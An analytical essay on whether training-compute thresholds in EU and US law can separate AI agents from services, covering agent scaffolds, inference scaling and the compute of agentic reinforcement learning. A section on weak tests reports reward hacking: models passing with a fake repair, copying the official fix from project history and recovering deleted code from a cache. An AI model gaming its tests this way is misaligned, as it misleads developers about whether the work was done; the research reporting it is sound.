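R is the largest fraction of untrained Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that fraction. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small, though neither can be computed directly in practice. The bound applies only to the Predictor itself. The paper says that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and it leaves the safety of such systems to future work.

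Their design puts a check in the surrounding software. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm compared with withholding it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. But anyone who controls the software can remove the check, and the training record would be the same with or without it. Bengio now expects the Predictor to have both uses. According to the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, Bengio said in April 2026 that it could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

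*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the project, argues that enough intelligence can lead to affordances and goals "trivially". If that is right, compute matters more to agency than the table of four systems suggests, because size alone would produce agency. It would then be reasonable to worry about every very large model, including the one behind the translation form, and the threshold would still not separate agents from services.

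So Scientist AI does not refute premise 1, but it does challenge premise 3. An official who read the training objective could tell a Scientist AI from a model rewarded for closing sales. The official would then know something about how each model tends to behave, and some of that information belongs in the EU's technical documentation. But the official could not get it from the number of operations, or use it to find out whether someone had since put the Scientist AI in a loop. LawZero itself would address misuse by controlling access. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest restricting use through a public version that accepts only factual questions and refuses to predict what an agent would do.

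### The version of the claim that survives

A threshold that cannot distinguish agents from services still regulates agents, because it affects everything made from the model, although critics of thresholds sometimes say otherwise. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations will have to report certain losses of control to New York, whether or not the state knew that an agent was running. In Europe, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to reduce the model's risks, including some that come from agents customers build. A strict cap on training compute would weaken every future agent.

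The first claim holds exactly, and at every threshold, for systems that share a model and have had little or no further training. The claim is weaker across a whole market, where compute may be a poor guide to agency but still of some use. How poor a guide it is depends on which models people choose for which jobs. Premise 2 is the most likely to fail. If training an agent came to require far more compute than training any service, and the law counted that training separately, a threshold would begin to separate agents from services.

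A legislature can keep using a training-compute threshold if it wants the makers of powerful models to test them and be accountable for them. If it wants to require licenses for general agents but not for translation services, it needs facts about the running system, such as which tools it has, who can stop it and whether it ever stops on its own.

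## Making an agent from a finished model without training it

The scaffold determines which tools a system has, who can stop it and whether it ever stops. Anyone with a copy of a finished model can write a scaffold. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a "harness", another word for the scaffold. The model contributes language, reasoning and proposals for action. The harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions are possible, where the system stores its progress and how it recovers from mistakes.

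### How the loop works

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is a convenient example because its scaffold's code is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold step by step. The scaffold first assembles a text called the prompt, which contains the user's request and instructions on, for example, which folders the agent may change and when it must ask for permission. The prompt also lists the available tools, each with a name, a plain description and the inputs it takes. One tool runs commands on the user's computer, and another searches the web.

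The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The scaffold runs the tool and sends the result back to the model in a longer prompt. One request from a user can set off hundreds of these calls.

The growing prompt is also the agent's memory. Codex resends the whole history with every call, so the service that runs the model does not need to store it. Because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length.

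The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and control returns to the user. The owner of the business assistant can add a timer that restarts the loop every evening with the same instruction, so the task never ends. The table shows one invented night, in which the assistant looks for customers for a firm that sells cake boxes.

| Round | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does |
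|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: search the web for new bakeries in Leeds | Runs the search and adds five results to the prompt |
| 2 | Tool call: open the second result | Adds the text of the page, which includes an email address |
| 3 | Tool call: email the bakery and offer free samples | Sends the email and adds "sent" to the prompt |
| 4 | Tool call: save a note to check for a reply tomorrow | Writes the note to a file |
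| 5 | Message: "Contacted one new bakery" | Ends the loop; the timer will restart it tomorrow with the note in the prompt |

Everything in the middle column is text. The bakery receives an email only because the scaffold has the password to an account and a rule for sending a certain kind of text as a message.

No step in the trace changes the model's parameters. If the assistant runs on the model from the Brussels file, that model's training compute will still be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP after ten years of nightly rounds. If the owner deletes the timer, the tools and the loop, the remaining program just takes in text and returns text. The owner could put that program behind a web form and sell translations, or put the files back to restore the agent.

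The model does not need a special format for tool calls. SWE-bench, a programming test, compares models by running them all in the same minimal loop, and early versions of that loop extracted commands from the model's ordinary text. Many developers train their models to use tools, which makes them better agents, but a firm that downloads such a model adds nothing to the model's training compute.

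The law has little to regulate when someone builds an agent from a finished model without training it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's threshold, the rescinded American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them covers inference. A threshold also places duties only on the model's developer, and Ansari lists the builder of a scaffold as a separate actor from the developer, the company that runs the model and the user.

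### Spending more computation on each task

A scaffold also lets its owner use more computation on a task, which often improves the result. Researchers call this inference scaling. The simplest method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and checks them before it answers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that this did little for earlier models and became effective once developers trained models for it with reinforcement learning. A firm that gets better answers through longer reasoning is therefore also relying on the developer's earlier training.

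Another method is to make many attempts and select the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 percent chance in fifty. But the extra attempts help only if the owner has a way to identify a successful one. A programmer can run an automatic test on fifty versions of a program, while no such test exists for fifty drafts of a sales letter. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that extra attempts are a better use of computation than extra training when the method for choosing among them is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

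A scaffold can also divide one decision among several calls to the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one such scaffold, Triframe. Before every action, one call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

These methods use many tokens but little computation compared with training. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of 642 programming tasks, two open-weight models used between 1.3 million and 3.7 million tokens for each task they solved. Processing 3.7 million tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly one eight-millionth of the computation used to train it.

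### How much training inference can replace

If extra inference lets a small model perform like a larger one, a developer could stay below a threshold and make up the difference later. Estimates of the exchange rate go back several years. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, relied on results from before 2025, which are now mainly of historical interest. The philosopher Toby Ord also drew on older studies for a rule of thumb, published in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

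effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference (four orders of magnitude more) would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, but it would perform like a model above both.

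A more recent paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), tests whether inference scaling would undermine a proposed treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP. One comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. To score 70 percent, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million inference tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300.

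| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks (data from before 2025) | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding (data from before 2025) | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Forethought, rule of thumb (2025, from older studies) | 10 times | About 5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond (2026) | About 14 times as many tokens | 10 times |
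| Ruiloba Portilla, a test of reasoning over long texts (2026) | About 10 times as many tokens | 10 times |

Ruiloba Portilla gives the GPQA difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The token ratio can also overstate the difference in computation, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. If developers had increased parameters and training data in proportion, the 10^24 model would have about a third as many parameters as the 10^25 model, and using 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much computation. Either comparison is rough, because the two groups contain different models, which may differ in more than training compute.

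The 2026 figures broadly support Ord's exchange rate, but there is disagreement about how far it extends. The example of the 10^24 model works only if the rate holds across four orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. On most of the benchmarks, however, newer models could use more tokens before their scores leveled off. Ord acknowledged plateaus but pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show that one model can keep improving over the whole range.

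The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a customer-service test, the smaller one gained more. A firm could probably run a routine service agent on a small model with a large token budget, but an agent for difficult technical work would still benefit from a larger model.

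### Inference at deployment and inference during training

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) draws a legally relevant distinction between the inference a company uses to serve a request and the inference a developer uses to make training material for another model.

Inference at deployment happens after training has ended, so the thresholds don't count it. Every task requires this computation again, which limits how widely anyone can use it. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks. This limit protects less against someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a person seeking information about biological weapons.

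Inference during training can give a model a permanent ability that would otherwise require extra computation at each use. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, using its neural network to search through possible moves and then training the network to predict the results of the search. After 40 days the network played at a professional level even without searching. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory do this successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla has since estimated that the cost of running a standard set of AI tests falls about 73-fold a year, which would make the long reasoning used for this training much cheaper to produce.

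The EU counts this second kind of inference toward its threshold. When the 100-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning for a customer, its training total does not change, but if its developer generates the same tokens as private training data for a new model, they add about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to the new model's total. The EU's oversight applies when a company puts a model on the market, so Ord worries that a laboratory could improve a model internally for some time before outsiders learned how capable it was.

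Ord's view of thresholds softened during 2025. In his February essay, he described inference at deployment as "breaking" the strategy, but in the October report he says that it complicates the strategy. He argues there that thresholds are still useful because large models also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute.

### Declaring an inference budget

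*The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that companies disclose inference directly. Caparelli Piochi argues that developers can match the most capable systems without the extra scrutiny by using extended inference with a model below the training-compute threshold. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, which makes it a less clear example of what extended inference can do alone.

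The argument also applies to agents. Caparelli Piochi describes a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold, with tools to run code and search the web. The model shows no dangerous ability in a single test at an ordinary budget, but when it runs in a loop with these tools, it can look for weak points, try attacks and read about newly published flaws until an attack works.

Under the proposed rule, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model. Officials would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. Providers would also have to test for dangerous abilities at that maximum budget and, in high-risk uses, keep records of the model's reasoning. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

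The declaration would make safety tests more realistic, but it would not identify agents. Suppose a provider declares a maximum of 50,000 tokens per call. A translation bureau might make one call per contract, while another firm's business assistant makes 300 calls a night and uses up to 15 million tokens. The declared budget is the same for both, so the provider would also have to report the number of calls and how they are connected to show the difference. The proposal also applies mainly where a provider controls the machines. For open-weight models, the proposal is only for a statement in the documentation, which would not cover how the two firms use their own copies.

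*The Inference Gap* also warns that an agent's total inference compute can far exceed its model's training compute. This is true only across a very large number of tasks. Each token takes three times as much computation in training as in use, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that is 30 trillion tokens. One assistant using 10 million tokens a day would need more than 8,000 years to reach that total, though three million such assistants would reach it in a day.

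### What a scaffold cannot add

In the formula for repeated attempts, a model that has no chance of succeeding on a single attempt gains nothing from more attempts. The same limit applies to scaffolds in general, although it is hard to say how much of an agent's skill comes from the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) points out that researchers rarely measure the model's and the scaffold's contributions separately.

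METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. It measured the length of the tasks each system could complete about half the time, with length defined as how long a task takes a skilled human. Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better than METR's. Raising the token limit for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

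Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in data on 18 models. In some cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialized one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, and scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. But they usually compared against one particular general scaffold, and the switch made some models worse. The two findings are compatible if a poorly suited scaffold wastes a lot of money and a more elaborate one adds little to a good simple loop. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that scaffolds mainly affected cost. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Failed attempts typically produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones, so giving up early does not explain the failures.

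One apparent exception is *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which GPT-5.4-mini with automatically built scaffolds outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. GPT-5.4-mini got a nearly perfect score on the benchmark where a reasoning shortcut was easiest to spell out. The system could still do worse than one designed by people when the method was harder to put into a scaffold.

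A scaffold can supply a method as well as tools such as a calculator or a database, but the model must still be able to carry out the steps left to it. The cake-box assistant can send a thousand emails a night, but if its model cannot write a persuasive email, its owner will need to train that model further or use a better one.

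## Training an existing model to act: methods and compute

A firm whose model lacks the skill for a job can train it further. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples of good work. For long tasks, developers now rely heavily on agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing multi-step tasks with tools. Most of the public evidence on how much compute this training takes comes from programming agents, because automatic tests can grade programs and several developers have published their methods in detail.

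### From a bug report to new parameters

Training starts with a collection of tasks. One task is based on a real bug report for Pillow, a Python library for editing images. According to the report, the function that inverts an image should flip every pixel but fails on pure black-and-white images. The AI developer packages the report with the library's code from before the repair and automatic tests that the repaired code should pass.

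The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its mistakes cannot damage anything outside. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave its model two tools, one to run commands and one to replace text in a file. The scaffold is the same kind of loop that runs an agent after release. The model reads the bug report, searches the code, edits a file, tests the change and submits its work. Each whole attempt is called a rollout, and *Arctic-SWE* cut rollouts off after 100 turns or 131,072 tokens.

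The model makes eight separate rollouts of the same task. They differ because the software picks each token at random, using the model's probabilities. After each one, the software runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. It then compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G) / G

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and A_i is the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight rollouts repair the function, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25.

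| Successes among 8 rollouts | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Early in one of their runs, Liu and colleagues found that 35 percent of rollouts were in groups where every attempt failed and 17 percent were in groups where every attempt succeeded. In response, they removed tasks that the model had mastered or kept failing.

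The last step changes the parameters. In simplified form,

update direction = Σ_i A_i × Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | h_t)

where y_t is a token the model wrote in rollout i, h_t is everything that came before it, π is the probability the model gave that token, and ∇ marks the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest. Tokens from successful rollouts become slightly more probable, and tokens from failed ones slightly less. The sum leaves out text that the tools returned, because the model did not write it. A successful rollout may contain pointless steps, which also gain probability, but over thousands of groups such steps turn up in failures too and their effects tend to cancel.

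Some versions of the method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, decided against this. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the division magnifies trivial differences between equally correct rollouts. Liu and colleagues tested the division and got scores 1.7 points lower on average.

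Most of the chips in such a run may be doing inference. Liu and colleagues used six of their machine's eight chips to generate rollouts and the other two to compute the updates. The rollouts also count as training compute by the logic of the EU's rules.

### When the tests reward the wrong thing

If the tests are weak, a model can earn the reward without fixing the bug. Pillow's test for the inversion bug calls the function but doesn't check the result. Liu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in the tests, and it earned the full reward with a "repair" that returned the image unchanged. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual quality check, 5,351 had tests that accepted at least one plausible but wrong repair.

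Training with stricter tests produced a better agent. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on 4,889 of these tasks, one with the original tests and one with stricter ones. After 200 updates, the copy trained with the stricter tests solved 59.1 percent of a separate set of problems. The copy trained with the original tests never solved more than 55.5 percent in 350 updates.

Models also learn to find answers that developers have left accessible. In one run, the sandbox contained the project's full history, including the official repair. The share of rollouts in which the model looked ahead in that history rose from about 5 percent at update 10 to 99 percent by update 200. Liu and colleagues now delete the history and block internet access. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. In both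 cases, training made the model better at using tools, but for a purpose the developers did not want.

### DeepSWE: 64 chips for six days

Together AI and the research team Agentica built an early open example, the programming agent described in *DeepSWE* (2025). They started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 4,500 tasks. Each update used 512 rollouts, eight for each of 64 tasks. Over 200 updates, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 23 to 42 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects.

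The run used 64 H100 chips for six days, or 518,400 seconds. With the European Commission's figure for the chip's peak speed, that gives at most

64 × 518,400 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Chips don't sustain peak speed for days, so the true figure was lower. At 40 percent of peak, it would be 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Alibaba reported training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the starting model, with 32 billion parameters, that implies training compute of 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The agent training added less than 0.5 percent to that.

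The EU's one-third rule would therefore not have made DeepSWE's developers a provider. They would have needed about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 70 times the most they could have used. The combined total of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP is also below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. If nobody could estimate Qwen3-32B's training compute, the Commission's substitute limit would apply. For a model without systemic risk, that limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost exactly the most that DeepSWE could have used.

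Together AI also had the trained agent make 16 attempts at each problem and used other software to choose among them. This extra inference raised the score from 42 to 59 percent. The 17-point gain was nearly as large as the 19-point gain from training.

### Arctic-SWE: one machine for three days

By October 2026, a much smaller run could produce a better agent. Liu and colleagues, mostly from the data company Snowflake and American universities, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Its score on 483 of the SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 47.4 to 62.0 percent after 340 updates on an existing public task set. Training on 7,500 tasks that the researchers had checked and partly rewritten raised it to 65.0 percent.

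Before this training, the small model already scored higher than DeepSWE did after its training. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different scaffolds and slightly different sets of problems. It still suggests that Alibaba's newer model already had much of the skill that Together AI had needed to train into the older one.

Liu and colleagues report a running time of 251,753 seconds, about 70 hours, for a 500-update reference run. They do not say whether that run produced either headline score, but it had the same limit on simultaneous sandboxes as their full-data runs. If a B200's peak speed is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the upper limit is

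8 × 251,753 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP

At the same pace, the 340 updates behind the 62.0 percent score would have taken at most 3.1 × 10^21.

Both figures are probably several times too high. In one timed run, the chips that compute updates spent 278 of every 454 seconds waiting for rollouts. The number of tokens provides a separate check on the compute used for updates. The 340 updates used 43,520 rollouts of at most 131,072 tokens each, or at most 5.7 billion tokens in total. By the 6 × N × D formula, training on them took no more than about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, excluding the compute used to generate the rollouts and the extra compute needed to process long texts.

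If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-4B on as many tokens as Qwen3, the starting model took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reference run added at most 0.5 percent. The legal result does not depend on this assumption, because the run would exceed the one-third threshold only if Alibaba had used fewer than about 570 billion tokens, far fewer than developers now use for such models. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,200 runs of this size, so neither of the larger thresholds is relevant.

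The training was difficult even though it took little computation. Liu and colleagues first tried two public training recipes on 160 tasks that the model could already sometimes solve. Both reached a success rate of about 70 percent and then became unstable, and one collapsed. This happened partly because the scaffold silently corrected badly formed tool calls, so the training rewarded the model despite its errors. With stricter checks and more consistent arithmetic between the two groups of chips, the success rate reached 95.8 percent and stayed high.

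Another project, FrogNano, reached 61.5 percent from the same starting model but used about six times as many rollouts. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to how good the agent is. The published recipe also lets others avoid much of the trial and error.

### Composer 2.5: more computation than the base model

Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor says on its *Composer* page that its own additional training accounts for 85 percent of the model's total compute. That implies the additional training used about 570 percent as much compute as the base run, compared with 14 percent for Heim and Koessler's highest figure for fine-tuning a language model in 2024.

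According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 followed the published training recipe for its predecessor, Composer 2. That recipe starts with continued pretraining on a large new collection of text, mostly code, and then uses reinforcement learning in sandboxes that imitate real Cursor sessions. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward.

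Cursor also changed how the model learns from individual mistakes. A rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a single bad one has little effect on the final reward. The training software inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

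Cursor has not published a total in FLOP, but the token counts in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) allow an estimate. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens. It continued from a late version of that model with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, and then used another 0.7 trillion to extend the length of text the model can handle. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so the estimate for the base is

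6 × 32 × 10^9 × 30.7 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP is the remaining 15 percent, the total is about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and Cursor's share is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times DeepSWE's maximum.

The estimate assumes that Cursor's percentage refers to operations, although it could refer to chip time or cost. It also assumes that Moonshot's own post-training, for which there is no published total, was small. An outside estimate is somewhat higher. *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026), a post on X, compares Composer 2.5's budget to training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which would take about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

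The legal conclusions would hold even if the estimates contained fairly large errors. If a modifier contributes a share s of total training compute, the ratio of its compute to the original model's is s / (1 − s), which exceeds one-third whenever s is above 25 percent. At 85 percent, Cursor would exceed one-third regardless of how much compute the base model used. With a base of 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP at any share above 41 percent, but would exceed 10^26 FLOP only above 94 percent.

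| | DeepSWE | Arctic-SWE, reference run | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-4B | Kimi K2.5 |
| Training of the starting model, in FLOP | 6.9 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23, if it used as many tokens as Qwen3 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Further training, in FLOP | At most 3.3 × 10^22 | At most 4.5 × 10^21 | About 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Further training relative to the starting model | Under 0.5% | About 0.5% or less | About 570% |
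| Passes the EU's one-third test | No | No | Yes |
| Total above 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Total above 10^26 | No | No | No |

Composer 2.5 is a counterexample to the claim that training a model to be an agent always takes little compute compared with the base run. It is weaker evidence that agents need so much compute, because Kimi K2.5 was already a good programming agent before Cursor trained it further. Cursor has not said how it divided the compute between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and additional training on code would also help a bounded service that completes one line at a time.

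In May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. On the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American states' threshold. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Cursor (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that the product is now called Grok Build. The one-third test would not apply to the new model because it covers only outside modifiers.

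### New ability or better use of old ability

If a few days of training can turn a weak agent into a good one, the model may already have had the skill. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds new abilities and how much it makes existing ones more reliable. This matters for thresholds because, if the training only draws out what the base model can already do, the compute used to train the base model still gives some indication of how capable an agent could become. If the training adds a great deal, a modest base model could become a far more capable agent than one would expect from that compute.

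The advantage formula gives some support to the view that training draws out existing skill. A group in which every rollout fails has no effect on the model, so the model must sometimes solve a task before it can learn from it. Together AI had this problem with two other sets of tasks, on which the model often failed every attempt and improved little. But a model that learns to solve easy problems reliably during training may begin to solve slightly harder ones occasionally, and the next updates can make those successes more frequent.

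One test compares the average score with best-of-K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20 percent of attempts and never solves problem B. If training raises its success rate on A to 90 percent and leaves B at zero, the average rises from 10 to 45 percent, but best-of-50 stays at about 50 percent because the model solves only one problem. If training also raises B to 10 percent, best-of-50 rises to nearly 100 percent.

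Several studies had found the first pattern, in which the average rises and best-of-K hardly changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both measures rose during reinforcement learning, on problems kept out of training and on tasks from CursorBench, the company's own test. It concluded that the training had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the "drawing out" view, but it isn't conclusive, because a skill the starting model rarely shows can look like a new one after training. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 5 percent chance of solving it in a best-of-50 test. If training raises its success rate to 10 percent, that chance rises to over 99 percent. To tell a rare skill from a new one, researchers would have to sample the starting model many thousands of times on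 each problem.

Cursor's researchers also found that a model's knowledge before reinforcement learning affects its performance afterward. They made three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterward. The gains from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 therefore came partly from knowledge added in continued pretraining, which the best-of-K curves don't measure because they start after that stage.

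| Test, all in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, tasks from Cursor's own engineers | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, work on a command line | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, bug repair in several programming languages | 65.1% | 73.7% |

Some of the improvement may come from a better fit between model and scaffold. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual in a different scaffold, almost the same as Composer 2. The gain on CursorBench is harder to explain this way because it is so large, though Cursor designed that test and trained Composer 2 for similar work.

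Arctic-SWE offers limited evidence that the training draws on skills the model already has. All its training tasks were in Python, yet on a harder test with several languages, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 21.8 points overall and by 21.5 points on the Python problems alone. The training probably improved general habits, such as searching the code before editing and finishing with a valid submission, since Python tasks would hardly have taught the model the syntax of other languages.

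A small model may also have limited capacity for new skills. In one run, the 4-billion-parameter model's score peaked after 250 updates and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200. When Liu and colleagues retested it on tasks it had mastered earlier, its average reward had dropped from about 0.95 to 0.85. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same settings lost almost nothing. The size of the base model therefore still matters even when the agent training takes little compute.

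### From programming agents to general ones

All three models are specialists, trained on bounded tasks that each have a clear end and usually a test that a computer can run. In terms of the earlier comparison between services and agents, this training lets a model carry out longer series of actions and use tools better, but it does not broaden the goal. An official who read the full training record would find thousands of requests to repair a program and then stop, but the owner could still run the finished model in a loop with a standing instruction and no end date.

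Such a model might do well outside programming. Composer 2 can run commands and search the web, which is enough for many office tasks, and Cursor invites customers to build their own agents on Composer 2.5. But a programming score is weak evidence of how well a model negotiates with a supplier or judges whether a stranger's email is honest, and none of these projects measured either skill.

Training a general agent directly could take more compute because the training has to cover more kinds of work. If an agent needed separate training in 100 fields, each at DeepSWE's maximum, the total would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to Qwen3-32B would pass the one-third test and bring the combined total just over 10^25. At 40 percent of peak speed, the added training would not pass the one-third test, and the combined total would stay below 10^25. The training total would also fall if skills carried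 over from one field to another, as they did between programming languages in Arctic-SWE.

Assigning rewards is also difficult because no automatic test can grade a sales campaign and real customers would take weeks to respond. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot used automatic checks where it could and had language models grade the rest for qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. A model trained on these grades can learn to score well without doing the job well, so Moonshot used several sets of grading criteria.

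Moonshot also trained Kimi K2.5 to divide a job among copies of itself. A coordinating model decides when to create helpers and what to give them, and only the coordinator learns. Its reward is

r = λ_1 × r_parallel + λ_2 × r_finish + r_perf

where r_parallel rewards it for creating helpers, r_finish for helpers that complete their assignments, and r_perf for the quality of the final result. The weights λ_1 and λ_2 shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counts. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, this raised the score from 60.6 percent for a single agent to 78.4 percent. The model also completed 63.3 percent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating an ordinary desktop computer.

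Kimi K2.5 is thus closer to a general agent than any of the three programming agents, and anyone can download it. Its published token counts imply that it used 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. It would reach the EU's 10^25 threshold only if Moonshot's post-training used at least another 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70 percent as much as all the earlier training.

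## Whether counting post-training would repair the threshold

Cursor used more computation on Composer 2.5 after the base run than Moonshot used on the base run, so an obvious remedy is to change what regulators count. Critics and defenders of thresholds have suggested four changes: adding all later training to the base model's total, setting a separate and much lower limit for post-training, counting the computation a model will use after release, and regulating the company instead of the model.

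Two hypothetical teams start from the 100-billion-parameter model of the earlier examples, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning. One team trains a mathematics tutor. The model reads a pupil's wrong answer, writes an explanation, and earns a reward if a simulated pupil then solves a similar problem. The other team trains an autonomous operator. The model runs a simulated firm for a month, with an inbox and a bank account, and its reward depends on the profit.

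### Adding all later training to the total

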